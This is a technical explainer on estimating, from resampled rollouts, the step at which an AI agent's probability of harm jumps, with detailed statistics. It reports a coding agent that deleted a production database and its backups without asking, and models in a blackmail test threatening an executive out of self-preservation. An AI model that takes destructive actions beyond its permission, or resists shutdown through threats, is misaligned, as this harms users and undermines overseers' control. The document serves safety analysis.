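# Change-Point Detection on Noisy Rollout Estimates of the Probability of Harm

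## Estimating the probability of harm at each step of an agent's run

Change-point detection is a branch of statistics for finding where the level or trend shifts in an ordered series of measurements. Researchers have recently applied it to AI agents, which are language models that work on a task in steps. At each step, the agent writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a shell command or a database query, and reads the result. When a run has ended in harm, an investigator can restart the agent many times from each earlier point and count how often harm follows. These counts give a noisy estimate of the probability of harm at each step, and the investigator can use change-point detection to look for the step at which the risk jumped.

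The method addresses the kind of question raised by an incident in April 2026, when a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. According to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, where companies test changes before release. Without asking, it deleted a storage volume at the hosting company Railway with one API call, and the business was in crisis for 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that the backups were on the same volume, that Railway required no confirmation, and that access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach one environment from another.

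The delete call is the most obvious step to have settled the outcome, since the data existed until then. The outcome may also have been nearly settled a little earlier, when the agent took up the idea of clearing the mismatch by deleting something. Or perhaps, given those tokens and no confirmation prompt, a deletion was fairly likely from the first step and no later step mattered much. Choosing between these readings requires the chance of deletion just before and just after each step, which a log of one run does not contain. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues give a simpler example. A model asked for a random number between 1 and 100 may answer 10, 37 or 86 from the same beginning. It may favour low numbers, but we can't tell that from a single answer. They therefore resample. In one of their tasks, a user keeps telling the model Gemma 3 27B that its answer is wrong, and the model has a command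 with which it can delete itself. To estimate how likely it is to do so on the next turn, they run that turn 30 times from the same conversation.

### Terms

A *prefix* is the recorded run up to and including step t, from which an investigator can restart the agent. A *rollout* is one fresh continuation from a prefix to the end, which a test or a judge then scores as harmful or not. The *harm probability* p(t) is the chance that a continuation from the prefix at step t ends in the defined harmful outcome. Write h(t) for the prefix, B for the total number of steps the agent may take, and Y = 1 for harm. Then

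p(t) = Pr(Y = 1 | h(t), this agent, B − t steps left).

The *harm curve* is the sequence of these probabilities over one run, starting from p(0), before the agent has done anything. Investigators can't observe it directly, so they estimate the probability at each prefix as the fraction of K rollouts that are harmful. Examining T prefixes therefore takes K × T rollouts.

The value of p(t) depends on the conditions in that formula. The agent means the model together with its prompts, tools and sampling settings, and a change in any of them changes the curve. Suppose the temperature is zero, so that the model always emits its most likely next word, and the environment is also deterministic. Every rollout then replays a run recorded at the same settings, and p(t) equals 1 at every prefix of a harmful run. The remaining budget matters because an agent with three steps left may be unable to finish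 or undo a deletion that it could have finished or undone with thirty. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a paper on training robot-control models, applies the same condition to success, noting that a success probability of zero certifies failure only for that policy, history and remaining budget. The curve also depends on the definition of harm. An investigator who counts only the loss of live data gets a different curve from one who also counts an attempted deletion that a permission check blocked.

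A *jump* is a rise in harm probability within a single step. A *ramp* is a rise spread over many steps, none of which accounts for most of it. Both are properties of the agent. A *change point* is a property of a fitted model. It is the step at which the model switches from one level or trend to another, and it need not correspond to a jump. For example, a model with two flat levels will have a change point even when it is fitted to a steady ramp. The usual way to find a change point is a *scan*, which computes a test statistic at every possible split of the curve and takes the largest. Noise can move the location of the largest value by several steps, so a careful analysis also gives a *confidence set for the location*, which contains every step that cannot be ruled out as the location of the jump at a stated error rate.

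### A run whose curve is known

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, constructs a four-step toy run that can be solved by hand. The first three steps are fair coin flips, and of these, only the second, a retrieval, affects the outcome. The fourth step, a tool call, copies the retrieval's value with probability q and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is w times the retrieval's value plus (1 − w) times the tool call's. Suppose q = 0.9, w = 0.5, and the recorded run is (0, 1, 1, 1), so the outcome is 1.

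With these weights the outcome can be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the curve shows an expected outcome, a sort of expected severity, rather than a probability as a true harm curve does. The arithmetic is the same. The expectation starts at 0.5, and the first coin doesn't change it. Once the retrieval comes out as 1, it contributes 0.5 to the outcome, and the other 0.5 follows with probability 0.9, so the expectation rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The third step changes nothing, and the tool call adds the remaining 0.05.

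| Prefix | Step just taken | Expected outcome | Change at this step | Effect of redrawing this step and all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 0.50 | | |
| 1 | inert coin flip | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | retrieval | 0.95 | +0.45 | −0.50 |
| 3 | inert coin flip | 0.95 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 4 | tool call | 1.00 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The last column holds what Mahale calls the marginal total effect. To compute it, one restarts just before the step, redraws everything from there on, averages the outcome, and subtracts the recorded outcome of 1. This gives the first coin flip exactly the same score as the retrieval, because a restart before the coin flip redraws the retrieval too. The marginal effect is the *level* of the curve just before the step, shifted by a constant, so neighbouring steps score the same where the curve is flat. Mahale proves that the tie holds on every run of this chain,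 so no threshold can separate the two steps. The difference in expected outcome between successive prefixes does separate them, because the inert steps change the expectation by zero on every run, while the retrieval always moves it up or down by 0.45.

Another way to separate the steps is to redraw one step while holding fixed the random numbers behind all later ones. Mahale finds that the inert steps then score exactly zero. But the retrieval also scores exactly zero on the roughly one in ten runs where the tool call reverses its value, because at w = 0.5 its direct contribution and its contribution through the tool call cancel. Differences along the curve avoid this problem because they average over what the tool call might do.

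Investigators also have to decide which question they are asking. Mahale compares the fixed-randomness measure with an earlier rule that assigns blame to the latest step whose effect still differs from zero. The earlier rule picked the tool call in all 60 draws, while the retrieval had the largest fixed-randomness effect in 52. Mahale does not call either wrong, which seems right, because the outcome became certain at the tool call but most of the change in expectation came at the retrieval. A harm curve shows both steps. It reaches 1 at the tool call and rises most steeply at the retrieval, and the steepest rise is what a search for a jump looks for.

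Mahale adds a caution for any method based on restarts. If q is 1, redrawing the tool call returns the recorded action every time, so the call's measured effect is zero even though it wrote the result. A flat stretch of a harm curve can therefore mean that a step was harmless, or that by then the agent was going to take that step anyway.

### What the true curve must do

Every harm curve is a *martingale* under the agent's own sampling, meaning that from any prefix, the average of p after the next step equals p now. The average is over everything the agent might do and everything the environment might return, so if some possible next steps raise the risk, others must lower it by enough to compensate. This property follows from the definition of p(t), which already averages over everything that can come next. It holds only if each rollout gets the number of steps that remained in the original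 run, because giving every rollout a full budget measures a different quantity.

A limit on the size of the changes follows. Write Δ(t) for p(t) − p(t − 1). Then

p(t)² − p(t − 1)² = Δ(t)² + 2 p(t − 1) Δ(t).

Add this up over the whole run and take the average over runs. The terms with the factor 2 vanish, because the average change from any given prefix is zero. On the left only the end and the start survive. At the end p is 0 or 1, so its square equals itself, and its average is p(0). What remains is

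expected sum of Δ(t)² = p(0) − p(0)² = p(0)(1 − p(0)).

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on how to allocate rollouts when training agents, gives this proof for the probability of success, and *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* has the same identity. The algebra is the same whether the binary outcome is a solved task or a deleted database. The identity also holds for Mahale's chain, where the outcome has three possible values and its variance replaces p(0)(1 − p(0)). The retrieval contributes 0.45² = 0.2025 on every run and the tool call contributes 0.0225 on average, for a total of 0.225, which equals the variance of the outcome.

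A step that moves the probability by at least δ adds at least δ² to the total squared change, so the expected number of such steps per run is at most p(0)(1 − p(0))/δ². For changes of 0.5 or larger, this limit is 1 when p(0) = 0.5 and 0.19 when p(0) = 0.05. These are averages over all runs from the same start, including the harmless ones, but an investigator has usually picked a run because it was harmful. For harmful runs alone, the same reasoning gives only the weaker limit (1 − p(0))/δ², which is 3.8 for p(0) = 0.05 and δ = 0.5 and so does little to constrain the number of large changes.

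The second fact is that a run that ended in harm begins at p(0) and finishes at 1, so its changes must add up to 1 − p(0). Every harmful run therefore contains some rise, and finding one proves nothing. Among runs that go on to end in harm, the expected change at the next step is also no longer zero. It equals the average of Δ² at that step divided by the current p, which is never negative. This follows from weighting each possible next prefix by its own chance of ending in harm. Harmful runs thus drift upwards even when the agent behaved as it ordinarily does at every step, so an upward slope is poor evidence that the agent malfunctioned. An investigator can reasonably ask whether one step accounts for most of the rise.

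### Measured curves for failed coding tasks

The main set of measured curves comes from *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The curves show the probability that a coding agent *succeeds*, so a drop in a curve means an equal rise in the probability of failure. Failure here means leaving a software bug unfixed rather than causing harm, so any use of these curves as a guide to harm curves is an extrapolation.

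The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from public software repositories in which hidden tests decide whether the agent's fix works. Shen and colleagues drew 150 tasks and let an agent attempt each one eight times, with at most 100 steps per attempt. The agent was the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, inside a minimal program that passes its commands to a shell. It succeeded in 68% of attempts, solving 77 tasks all eight times and 28 tasks never. The study kept only the 21 tasks with two to six successes, because the success probability starts near zero and can hardly fall on a task the agent almost never solves, and a failed run is a rare accident on a task it almost always solves. From the failed attempts on these 21 tasks, Shen and colleagues obtained 47 runs, at most three per task, whose intermediate states they could reconstruct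 exactly. They repeated the procedure with a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 34% of its attempts and yielded 60 failed runs from 33 tasks.

For each run, they rebuilt the state of the software after a given step, gave the agent its recorded messages up to that point, and let it continue with the steps it had left. They first ran eight of these rollouts at every fifth step up to step 50 and at every tenth step after that. Where neighbouring estimates differed by 0.25 or more, they ran more at the midpoint to narrow the gap between the two steps, if possible to a single step. They then gave the two ends of the largest drop 32 rollouts each, and used more to find the earliest step after which success was demonstrably unlikely. A curve took 331 rollouts on average, and the 47 curves together took 15,576.

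Raw estimates from so few rollouts are noisy, and every upward error creates a spurious drop after it. Shen and colleagues therefore read the shape of a curve from its *isotonic fit*, the best-fitting curve that never reverses direction. From it they compute the *concentration* C, the largest one-step change divided by the sum of all changes in the same direction. If C is close to 1, one step accounts for nearly the whole loss. They call a failure a cliff when C is at least 0.5 and erosion otherwise, and both kinds are common in their data. The fit also flattens real recoveries, of which they found two among the 47.

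Two runs show the extremes. In the first, the agent tries to fix a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib (task matplotlib-25960), and in the second, a bug in the algebra package SymPy (sympy-13877).

| Run | Prefix | Successes / rollouts | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib-25960 | 5 | 9/32 | 0.72 |
| | 6 | 0/32 | 1.00 |
| | 17 | 1/16 | 0.94 |
| | 49 | 0/16 | 1.00 |
| sympy-13877 | 0 | 4/8 | 0.50 |
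| | 5 | 6/8 | 0.25 |
| | 7 | 20/32 | 0.63 successes, so 0.38 |
| | 34 | 0/16 | 1.00 |

In the Matplotlib run, the agent had confirmed the bug and was reading the right class at step 5. At step 6 it searched for a different class, believing the fault must be there, and none of 32 rollouts from that point succeeded. C is 0.95. The file search itself was harmless, but the agent's hypothesis had changed. The cliff is less dramatic than the label suggests, because the agent was already failing 72% of the time at step 5. One of 16 rollouts from step 17 succeeded, so 0 out of 32 at step 6 does not mean the probability of success was zero.

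In the SymPy run, the agent formed a wrong idea about the cause at around step 7 and pursued it for more than twenty steps while its chances of success gradually fell. The largest single drop in the fitted curve is at step 6, but it accounts for only a fifth of the loss (C = 0.20), so reporting step 6 as the place where the run went wrong would be misleading.

The study also tested whether reading the transcript could replace this procedure, by asking four language models to mark the first mistake in each of the 47 runs. Of the 162 steps they named, 7 fell inside the interval with the largest drop in success probability. For 107 of the 162, 16 rollouts on either side of the named step showed no detectable drop. The models tended to mark the step where a wrong diagnosis appeared in full or where the agent acted on it, but the success probability had often fallen before then.

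It is uncertain how far this carries over from coding failures to harm. The arithmetic is the same, but the typical starting point differs. These tasks were chosen so that failure was neither rare nor certain, whereas p(0) for a serious harm will usually be close to zero, so the probability has to rise from near zero to 1 during a harmful run. An irreversible deletion also takes only one call, while a bug can be left unfixed in many ways. That might make harm curves steeper, but coding failures can't show whether it does.

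### Resampling in a blackmail scenario

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work in which the outcome is itself a harmful act. In its scenario, a model is an email assistant at a fictional firm and learns from the inbox that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. Macar and colleagues collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and generated 100 rollouts for every sentence of the model's reasoning. For each rollout, they kept everything before the sentence and let the model continue afresh. Another language model judged whether the rollout ended in blackmail. Shen and colleagues used the same resampling method, but with tool calls as the steps instead of sentences.

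They measured how far the distribution of outcomes shifts when the model writes something different in place of a given sentence. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The divergence has no sign, so it does not distinguish a sentence that encouraged blackmail from one that discouraged it. They then averaged the values by type of sentence and did not publish a harm curve for each run. On the plain version of the measure, all types looked about equally important.

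Removing a sentence often barely changes the outcome, because models repeat themselves and the same thought turns up a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore also computed the effect using only the rollouts in which the thought never came back. By this measure, sentences that laid out a plan had noticeably larger effects, while declarations of self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival") had a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near even odds, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of roughly three percentage points. An ordinary harm curve does not filter rollouts this way, so if the agent would have arrived at the plan a few sentences later anyway, the curve stays flat where the plan first appears. The flat curve correctly shows that this step did not raise the risk, but it is misleading about whether the plan mattered.

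In another part of the same paper, the task is to decide whether to interview a job candidate. There, a sentence's effect is exactly the difference between successive prefixes, which is the probability of a yes after the sentence minus the probability before it. Sentences such as "Therefore, the answer is no" are followed by a final no in 99% of cases, but their effect is tiny because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer. Mahale's chain illustrates the same point, but this result comes from a real model.

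*Thought Branches* also reports a clear ramp. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and kept runs in which it gave that answer without mentioning the hint. For 40 questions, they pasted growing portions of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint and ran 100 rollouts from each point. The share of rollouts giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no spike at any one sentence, and the abstract calls the influence "smooth and cumulative". The curve tracks a wrong answer rather than a harmful act, and it is not p(t) for the model that wrote the reasoning, because the rollouts came from a model that had not seen the hint. It does show that a bias can build up over a whole chain of reasoning without any single sentence being responsible.

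## How many rollouts a jump of a given size needs

The measured curves described so far use 8 to 100 rollouts per prefix. The number needed depends on the size of the jump the investigator wants to find and on the probability of harm before the jump.

### Noise in one estimate and in a difference

Suppose the K rollouts from a prefix are independent and each ends in harm with probability p. The harmful fraction is then right on average, and its variance is

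p(1 − p)/K.

The square root of this, the standard error, gives the typical size of the error. To judge a step, an investigator has to compare two prefixes, and the variances of two independent estimates add. The standard error of the difference is therefore

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/K + p₂(1 − p₂)/K ],

which is about 1.4 times the standard error of either estimate when p₁ and p₂ are close.

| K | One estimate, p = 0.5 | One estimate, p = 0.1 | Difference, both near 0.5 | Difference, both near 0.1 |
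|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.177 | 0.106 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 32 | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.071 | 0.042 |

The error is proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of rollouts per prefix, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Even with 100 rollouts per prefix, the estimates for two prefixes with the same harm probability near 0.5 will differ by more than 0.14 about one time in twenty.

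For a drop of 0.3 at K = 32, Shen and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.08 for the estimate on each side of the drop. The drop should be compared with its own standard error, which is about 0.11, so it is a little under three standard errors.

At K = 8, noise can easily be mistaken for a real jump. Shen and colleagues look more closely when the estimate falls by 0.25, which is a difference of only two rollouts. If the true probability is 0.5 at both prefixes, chance produces a fall at least that large 23% of the time. These false alarms matter little in their procedure, which then collects more rollouts, but they would matter a good deal to someone who plotted eight rollouts per prefix and read the jumps off the plot.

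### Intervals near 0 and 1

Most textbooks give the Wald interval as a simple 95% interval for a proportion. It is the observed fraction p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with p̂ replacing the unknown p in the standard error. It fails badly near 0, where a harm curve often begins, and near 1, where the curve always ends if the run was harmful.

The problem is clearest when no rollout in a batch is harmful. Then p̂ and the estimated standard error are both 0, and *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) notes that the interval shrinks to a single point at any confidence level. With K = 8 and a true harm probability of 0.05, about 66% of batches will contain no harmful rollout, and each will give an interval from 0 to 0, which misses the true value. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true value only about a third of the time.

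*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that the probability that a nominal 95% interval contains the true value rises and falls erratically as the sample grows, so larger samples help less than one would expect. At p = 0.5, this probability is 95.1% for 17 trials and 90.4% for 18. At p = 0.005, it climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The usual rules of thumb, such as requiring at least five expected events, don't prevent these drops.

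The Wilson interval changes one thing. It keeps every value of p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √[p(1 − p)/K],

so the standard error comes from the candidate value p and not from the observed fraction. A candidate of 0.05 has a positive standard error even if the observed fraction is 0, and the interval no longer collapses. Solving for p, with x harmful rollouts and z = 1.96, gives the limits

(x + z²/2)/(K + z²) ± [z√K/(K + z²)] √[p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4K)].

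The midpoint is the fraction of harmful rollouts after adding about two harmful and two harmless rollouts to the data, which pulls extreme estimates towards 0.5.

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes a value of p only if, under that value, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or of a count at least as low, is less than 2.5%. This guarantees at least 95% coverage, but the intervals are usually wider than necessary. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) describes the Wilson interval as a compromise between the two.

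| Harmful rollouts | Simple interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.32 | 0 to 0.37 |
| 2 of 8 | −0.05 to 0.55 | 0.07 to 0.59 | 0.03 to 0.65 |
| 0 of 32 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.11 | 0 to 0.11 |
| 8 of 32 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.13 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.43 |

For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that behaves very similarly. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) instead recommends a variant of the Wilson interval that adds four invented observations to the data and then applies the simple formula. For harm curves, the choice among these three matters much less than avoiding the simple interval.

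The choice between the Wilson and exact bounds can matter for a one-sided claim that a probability is near 0 or 1. Shen and colleagues declare a coding run lost when the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound on its success probability falls below 0.15. If no rollout succeeds, this happens after 16 rollouts. But an agent that still succeeds 15% of the time has a 7.4% chance of failing 16 times in a row, which is above the nominal 5% error rate. The exact bound requires 19 rollouts. Their schedule allows 24 at such a point, which is enough under either method. The same calculation applies to showing that harm had become nearly certain by some step, with harmless rollouts in place of successes.

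### What zero harmful rollouts leaves open

If 30 rollouts from an early prefix produce no harm, a harm probability of almost 10% at that point is still compatible with the data at the usual 5% level. With harm probability p, the chance of 30 harmless rollouts is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.095. For K harmless rollouts, setting (1 − p)^K equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/K. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use this rule when reporting a series of operations without complications.

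If none of 8 rollouts is harmful, the exact calculation puts the upper limit on the probability of harm at 31%. If none of 100 is harmful, the limit is 3%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 rollouts with none harmful, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995.

The same uncertainty affects any comparison that starts from zero. If none of 30 rollouts is harmful before a step and 5 of 30 are harmful after it, the difference is not quite significant at the 5% level. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.052, the probability that chance would divide five harmful rollouts at least this unevenly between two equal groups. Six harmful rollouts after the step would be enough. With eight rollouts on each side and none harmful before the step, five must be harmful after it to reach the 5% level, because four gives p = 0.077.

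A small check can miss a real difference. To confirm that their restart procedure had not altered the agent, Shen and colleagues took five runs and compared eight rollouts from the start of each with eight original attempts at the same task. Fisher's test found no significant difference in any run. In one, however, the rollouts succeeded 0 times out of 8 and the original attempts 2 out of 8, and eight samples per group are too few to tell whether that gap was due to chance.

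### Rollouts needed for a given jump

The usual convention is to run enough rollouts for an 80% chance of detecting a jump from p₁ to p₂, using a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate and allows for a change in either direction. This chance of detection is called the power of the test.

If there is no jump, both prefixes share one harm probability, which the average p̄ = (p₁ + p₂)/2 stands in for. The difference between the two estimates then has standard error √[2p̄(1 − p̄)/K], and the test declares a jump when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 times that. If there is a jump of size δ = p₂ − p₁, the observed difference centres on δ with standard error √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/K}. For 80% of outcomes to clear the threshold, δ has to lie 0.84 of these standard errors above it:

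δ = 1.96 √[2p̄(1 − p̄)/K] + 0.84 √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/K}.

Solving for K gives

K = { 1.96 √[2p̄(1 − p̄)] + 0.84 √[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] }² / δ².

For a jump from 0.10 to 0.40, p̄ is 0.25. The first term in the braces is 1.96 × √0.375 = 1.200, and the second is 0.84 × √0.33 = 0.483. Their sum is 1.683, and its square is about 2.83. Dividing by 0.09 gives 31.5, which rounds up to 32 rollouts at each prefix.

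| Before | After | Jump | Sum of the two p(1 − p) | Rollouts per prefix | For 60 prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.320 | 10 | 600 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.330 | 32 | 1,920 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.108 | 88 | 5,280 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 141 | 8,460 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.495 | 392 | 23,520 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.039 | 769 | 46,140 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.004 | about 7,830 | about 470,000 |

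The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is crude for the smallest samples. Fisher's exact test is stricter and would require about 38 rollouts where the table lists 32. The table's figures also apply only if the investigator chose the pair of prefixes beforehand. Picking the most suspicious of sixty steps requires a stricter significance level and therefore more rollouts. A method that pools rollouts over several prefixes on each side of a jump can use fewer rollouts per prefix.

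Three rows have the same jump of 0.10, and the number of rollouts needed rises from 88 to 392 as the starting probability moves from 0.01 to the middle of the range. A jump of fixed size is therefore easier to detect from a low starting probability, because the estimates are less noisy. Rare harms still need many rollouts because the changes that matter are usually small when the harm probability is around 1%. Tripling the risk from 0.01 to 0.03 is a serious change, but it is a jump of only 0.02. The variance is about 13 times smaller than for the step from 0.45 to 0.55, but the squared jump is 25 times smaller, so the number of rollouts roughly doubles. For a tripling from a small starting probability p₁, the formula reduces to about 8/p₁ rollouts per prefix, so a harm ten times rarer needs ten times as many rollouts.

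This is also why a margin of error that seems small can be useless for a rare harm. A margin of plus or minus 0.02 is good for a probability of 0.5, but it is twice as large as a probability of 0.01. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* recommends setting the margin of error as a fraction of the probability. A standard error equal to a fifth of the probability requires 25 rollouts at p = 0.5 and 2,475 at p = 0.01.

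In a harmful run the curve ends at 1, so if p(0) is small and a single step carries most of the rise, ten or twenty rollouts per prefix will reveal the jump. It takes many more to tell whether some early step raised the risk from 1% to 3% and so made the later jump more likely. If the rise were instead spread evenly over 60 steps, each would add about 0.017, and testing any one of them near the middle of the curve would take roughly 14,000 rollouts per prefix.

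Using too few rollouts also exaggerates the jumps that reach significance. At K = 8, a true jump from 0.10 to 0.40 has only about a 27% chance of passing the test, and it passes only if the observed difference exceeds about 0.42, compared with the true difference of 0.30. A comparison in Shen and colleagues has the same problem. For 13 runs, the success rate of the eight original attempts at the task was at least 0.10 higher than that of rollouts from the start of the run, although both estimate the same probability. Shen and colleagues then made eight fresh attempts for each run, and the success rate was lower than the original in nine cases and higher in none. They attribute the decline to how they had selected the runs.

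### The cost of a whole curve

A run of 60 steps has 60 prefixes whose outcome is still open, counting the one before the first step, so estimating its whole curve takes 60 × K rollouts, as shown in the last column of the table. At K = 32, finding out why one run went wrong takes 1,920 rollouts. Later prefixes leave fewer steps to run, so if each rollout uses its whole remaining budget, the average rollout lasts about 30 steps and the total is about 58,600 agent steps.

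Shen and colleagues' coding runs averaged 61 steps, so the comparison is fairly direct. Their 331 rollouts per curve covered only about 24 prefixes, with about 14 rollouts each. Allocating rollouts adaptively makes curves practical to estimate, but leaves many prefixes with only eight rollouts and some with none.

Resampling plain text is cheaper because it doesn't require rebuilding a software environment for each rollout. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's answers to questions and short writing tasks at every token (a word or fragment of a word). They report that this took about a million tokens and cost about two dollars per answer, and they still limited themselves to 30 examples per task because of the cost.

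### Two checks on small numbers of rollouts

Shen and colleagues tested how repeatable estimates from K = 8 rollouts are. They took three prefixes from each of the first ten runs and repeated the eight rollouts at each prefix with fresh random seeds. The median gap between the two success estimates was 0.00, and the largest was 0.38, or three rollouts in eight. The two estimates were identical at 21 of the 30 prefixes.

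These figures make eight rollouts look more precise than they are. At 15 of the 30 prefixes, no rollout succeeded either time, and ten of those 15 were the last prefix of a failed run, where the agent had been about to submit a wrong fix or had only one step left. Agreement is expected at such points. At the other 15 prefixes, the median gap was one rollout in eight, and four gaps were 0.25 or more. The 0.38 gap could be binomial noise alone, since two batches of eight rollouts with a 50% chance of success differ by at least that much about 21% of the time. The check supports using the formulas above, because repeating the procedure added no obvious noise beyond the binomial kind, but it doesn't support using K = 8 to measure a jump.

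Bigelow and colleagues normally drew 30 completions for each likely alternative token at each position, then fitted a Bayesian change-point model to a curve of how far the distribution of final answers had moved from its starting point. To test smaller samples, they refitted the model using subsets of the 30 completions and compared the *number* of change points per answer. With 10 to 20 completions, these counts correlated well with those from all 30, and the researchers concluded that half the compute would give similar results.

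This is weak support for someone who wants to know which step raised the risk. Two analyses that each find one change point would count as agreeing even if those points were twenty tokens apart. The smaller samples were also drawn from the same 30 completions, so a subsample of 20 contains two-thirds of the data behind the full result. Averaged over the seven tasks, only about 29% of answers had any detected change, so agreement about flat curves probably accounts for part of the correlation. A more useful check would draw fresh completions and compare the positions of the change points. The outcomes here were also answers and story endings, and nobody has run the equivalent check on harm curves.

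### Using the same random draws at neighbouring prefixes

All the figures so far assume that the rollouts from one prefix are independent of those from the next. An investigator can do better by making them dependent on purpose. Simulation researchers call the technique *common random numbers*. Rollout 1 from prefix t − 1 and rollout 1 from prefix t use the same random draws for every later step, as do the two rollouts numbered 2, and so on. Averaged over many draws, the difference in harm is still p(t) − p(t − 1), but its variance becomes

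[ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2c ] / K,

where c is the covariance between paired outcomes. If a draw that leads to harm from one prefix also tends to lead to harm from the other, c is positive and the noise partly cancels. If the outcomes are unrelated, c is zero and the pairing gains nothing.

Because the outcomes are yes or no, pairing can reduce the variance only so far. In the best case, every draw that causes harm from the safer prefix also causes it from the riskier one. Only a fraction δ of the pairs then disagree, and the variance of the difference falls to δ(1 − δ)/K. For a jump from 0.45 to 0.55, that is 0.09/K, less than a fifth of the 0.495/K from independent draws. For 0.10 to 0.40 it is 0.21/K against 0.33/K, and for 0.01 to 0.03 it is about half the independent variance. Pairing therefore helps most with small changes in the middle of the range, and rare harms still need many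 rollouts even with perfect pairing.

It is harder to tell whether agent rollouts stay paired. To pick each token, a language model divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per possible token, where each segment's length is the token's probability, and chooses the token whose segment contains a random number. Two rollouts with the same random number choose the same token only if the number falls where that token's segments in the two rollouts overlap. Once the rollouts' contexts differ, their token probabilities differ too, and a small change to an early segment shifts the boundaries of all the later ones.

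Mahale worked out how much agreement between two rollouts is lost by sharing a random number. Let TV be the total variation distance between the two token distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. No method can make the rollouts agree with probability above 1 − TV. Maximal coupling reaches this limit, but it needs both distributions when drawing each token, which takes an extra pass through the model at each step. Sharing the random number usually falls well short of the limit. In a simulation with 32 possible tokens and TV of about 0.18, the rollouts agreed 82% of the time with maximal coupling and 41% with a shared number. At the same TV, across vocabularies from 32 to 100,000 tokens and several shapes of distribution, agreement stayed at 82% with maximal coupling but ranged from 63% down to 0.4% with a shared number.

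Mahale used synthetic distributions and did not run a language model. Only the limit 1 − TV carries over to other settings. The other percentages change with the vocabulary and with how one generates the difference between the distributions. The limit is still discouraging for long rollouts. At 82% agreement per token, two rollouts write the same ten tokens in a row only 14% of the time, and one agent step can take hundreds of tokens. Rollouts can differ in wording and still end the same way, so the correlation between outcomes may outlast the agreement between tokens. An investigator would have to run a few dozen pairs and compute c to find out how long the correlation lasts in real agents before relying on it.

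Mahale's analysis implies that the random number for each draw should depend only on its position in the run and the number of the rollout. An ordinary generator advances with every call, so the draws fall out of alignment as soon as one rollout makes an extra call. The analysis also implies that the model must return the same probabilities for the same input, which ordinary servers do not guarantee. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero included 80 different texts, because the computation varied with the load on the server.

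Common random numbers also make the errors at neighbouring prefixes depend on each other. A scan designed for independent counts will use the wrong variance, so the investigator has to estimate the correct one from the paired differences.

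## Locating a single jump

In the simplest model that uses all the prefixes at once, the harm probability is p₁ at every prefix before some step τ and p₂ from step τ on. The number of harmful rollouts at each prefix follows a binomial distribution with K trials, and the counts at different prefixes are independent. The investigator doesn't know p₁, p₂ or τ, and mainly wants to estimate τ.

Statisticians developed change-point methods largely for historical and industrial series, such as the dates of mining accidents. Such a series usually has one observation per time point, errors at neighbouring times may be correlated, and the analyst has to estimate the noise level from the same data. Rollout counts are easier to work with. Each prefix has its own fresh rollouts, so the errors are independent unless the investigator has deliberately shared random numbers between prefixes. The variance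 of each estimate is p(1 − p)/K, so the noise level does not have to be estimated separately. Unlike someone studying a historical series, the investigator can also collect more data at any point by running more rollouts from that prefix.

### The likelihood-ratio scan

Take a stretch of the run with n rollouts in total, of which m were harmful. If one probability p applies to all of them, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

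m log p + (n − m) log(1 − p).

It is largest when p equals the observed fraction m/n. Substituting that value gives

ℓ(n, m) = m log m + (n − m) log(n − m) − n log n,

where 0 log 0 counts as 0. This measures how well a single level fits the stretch.

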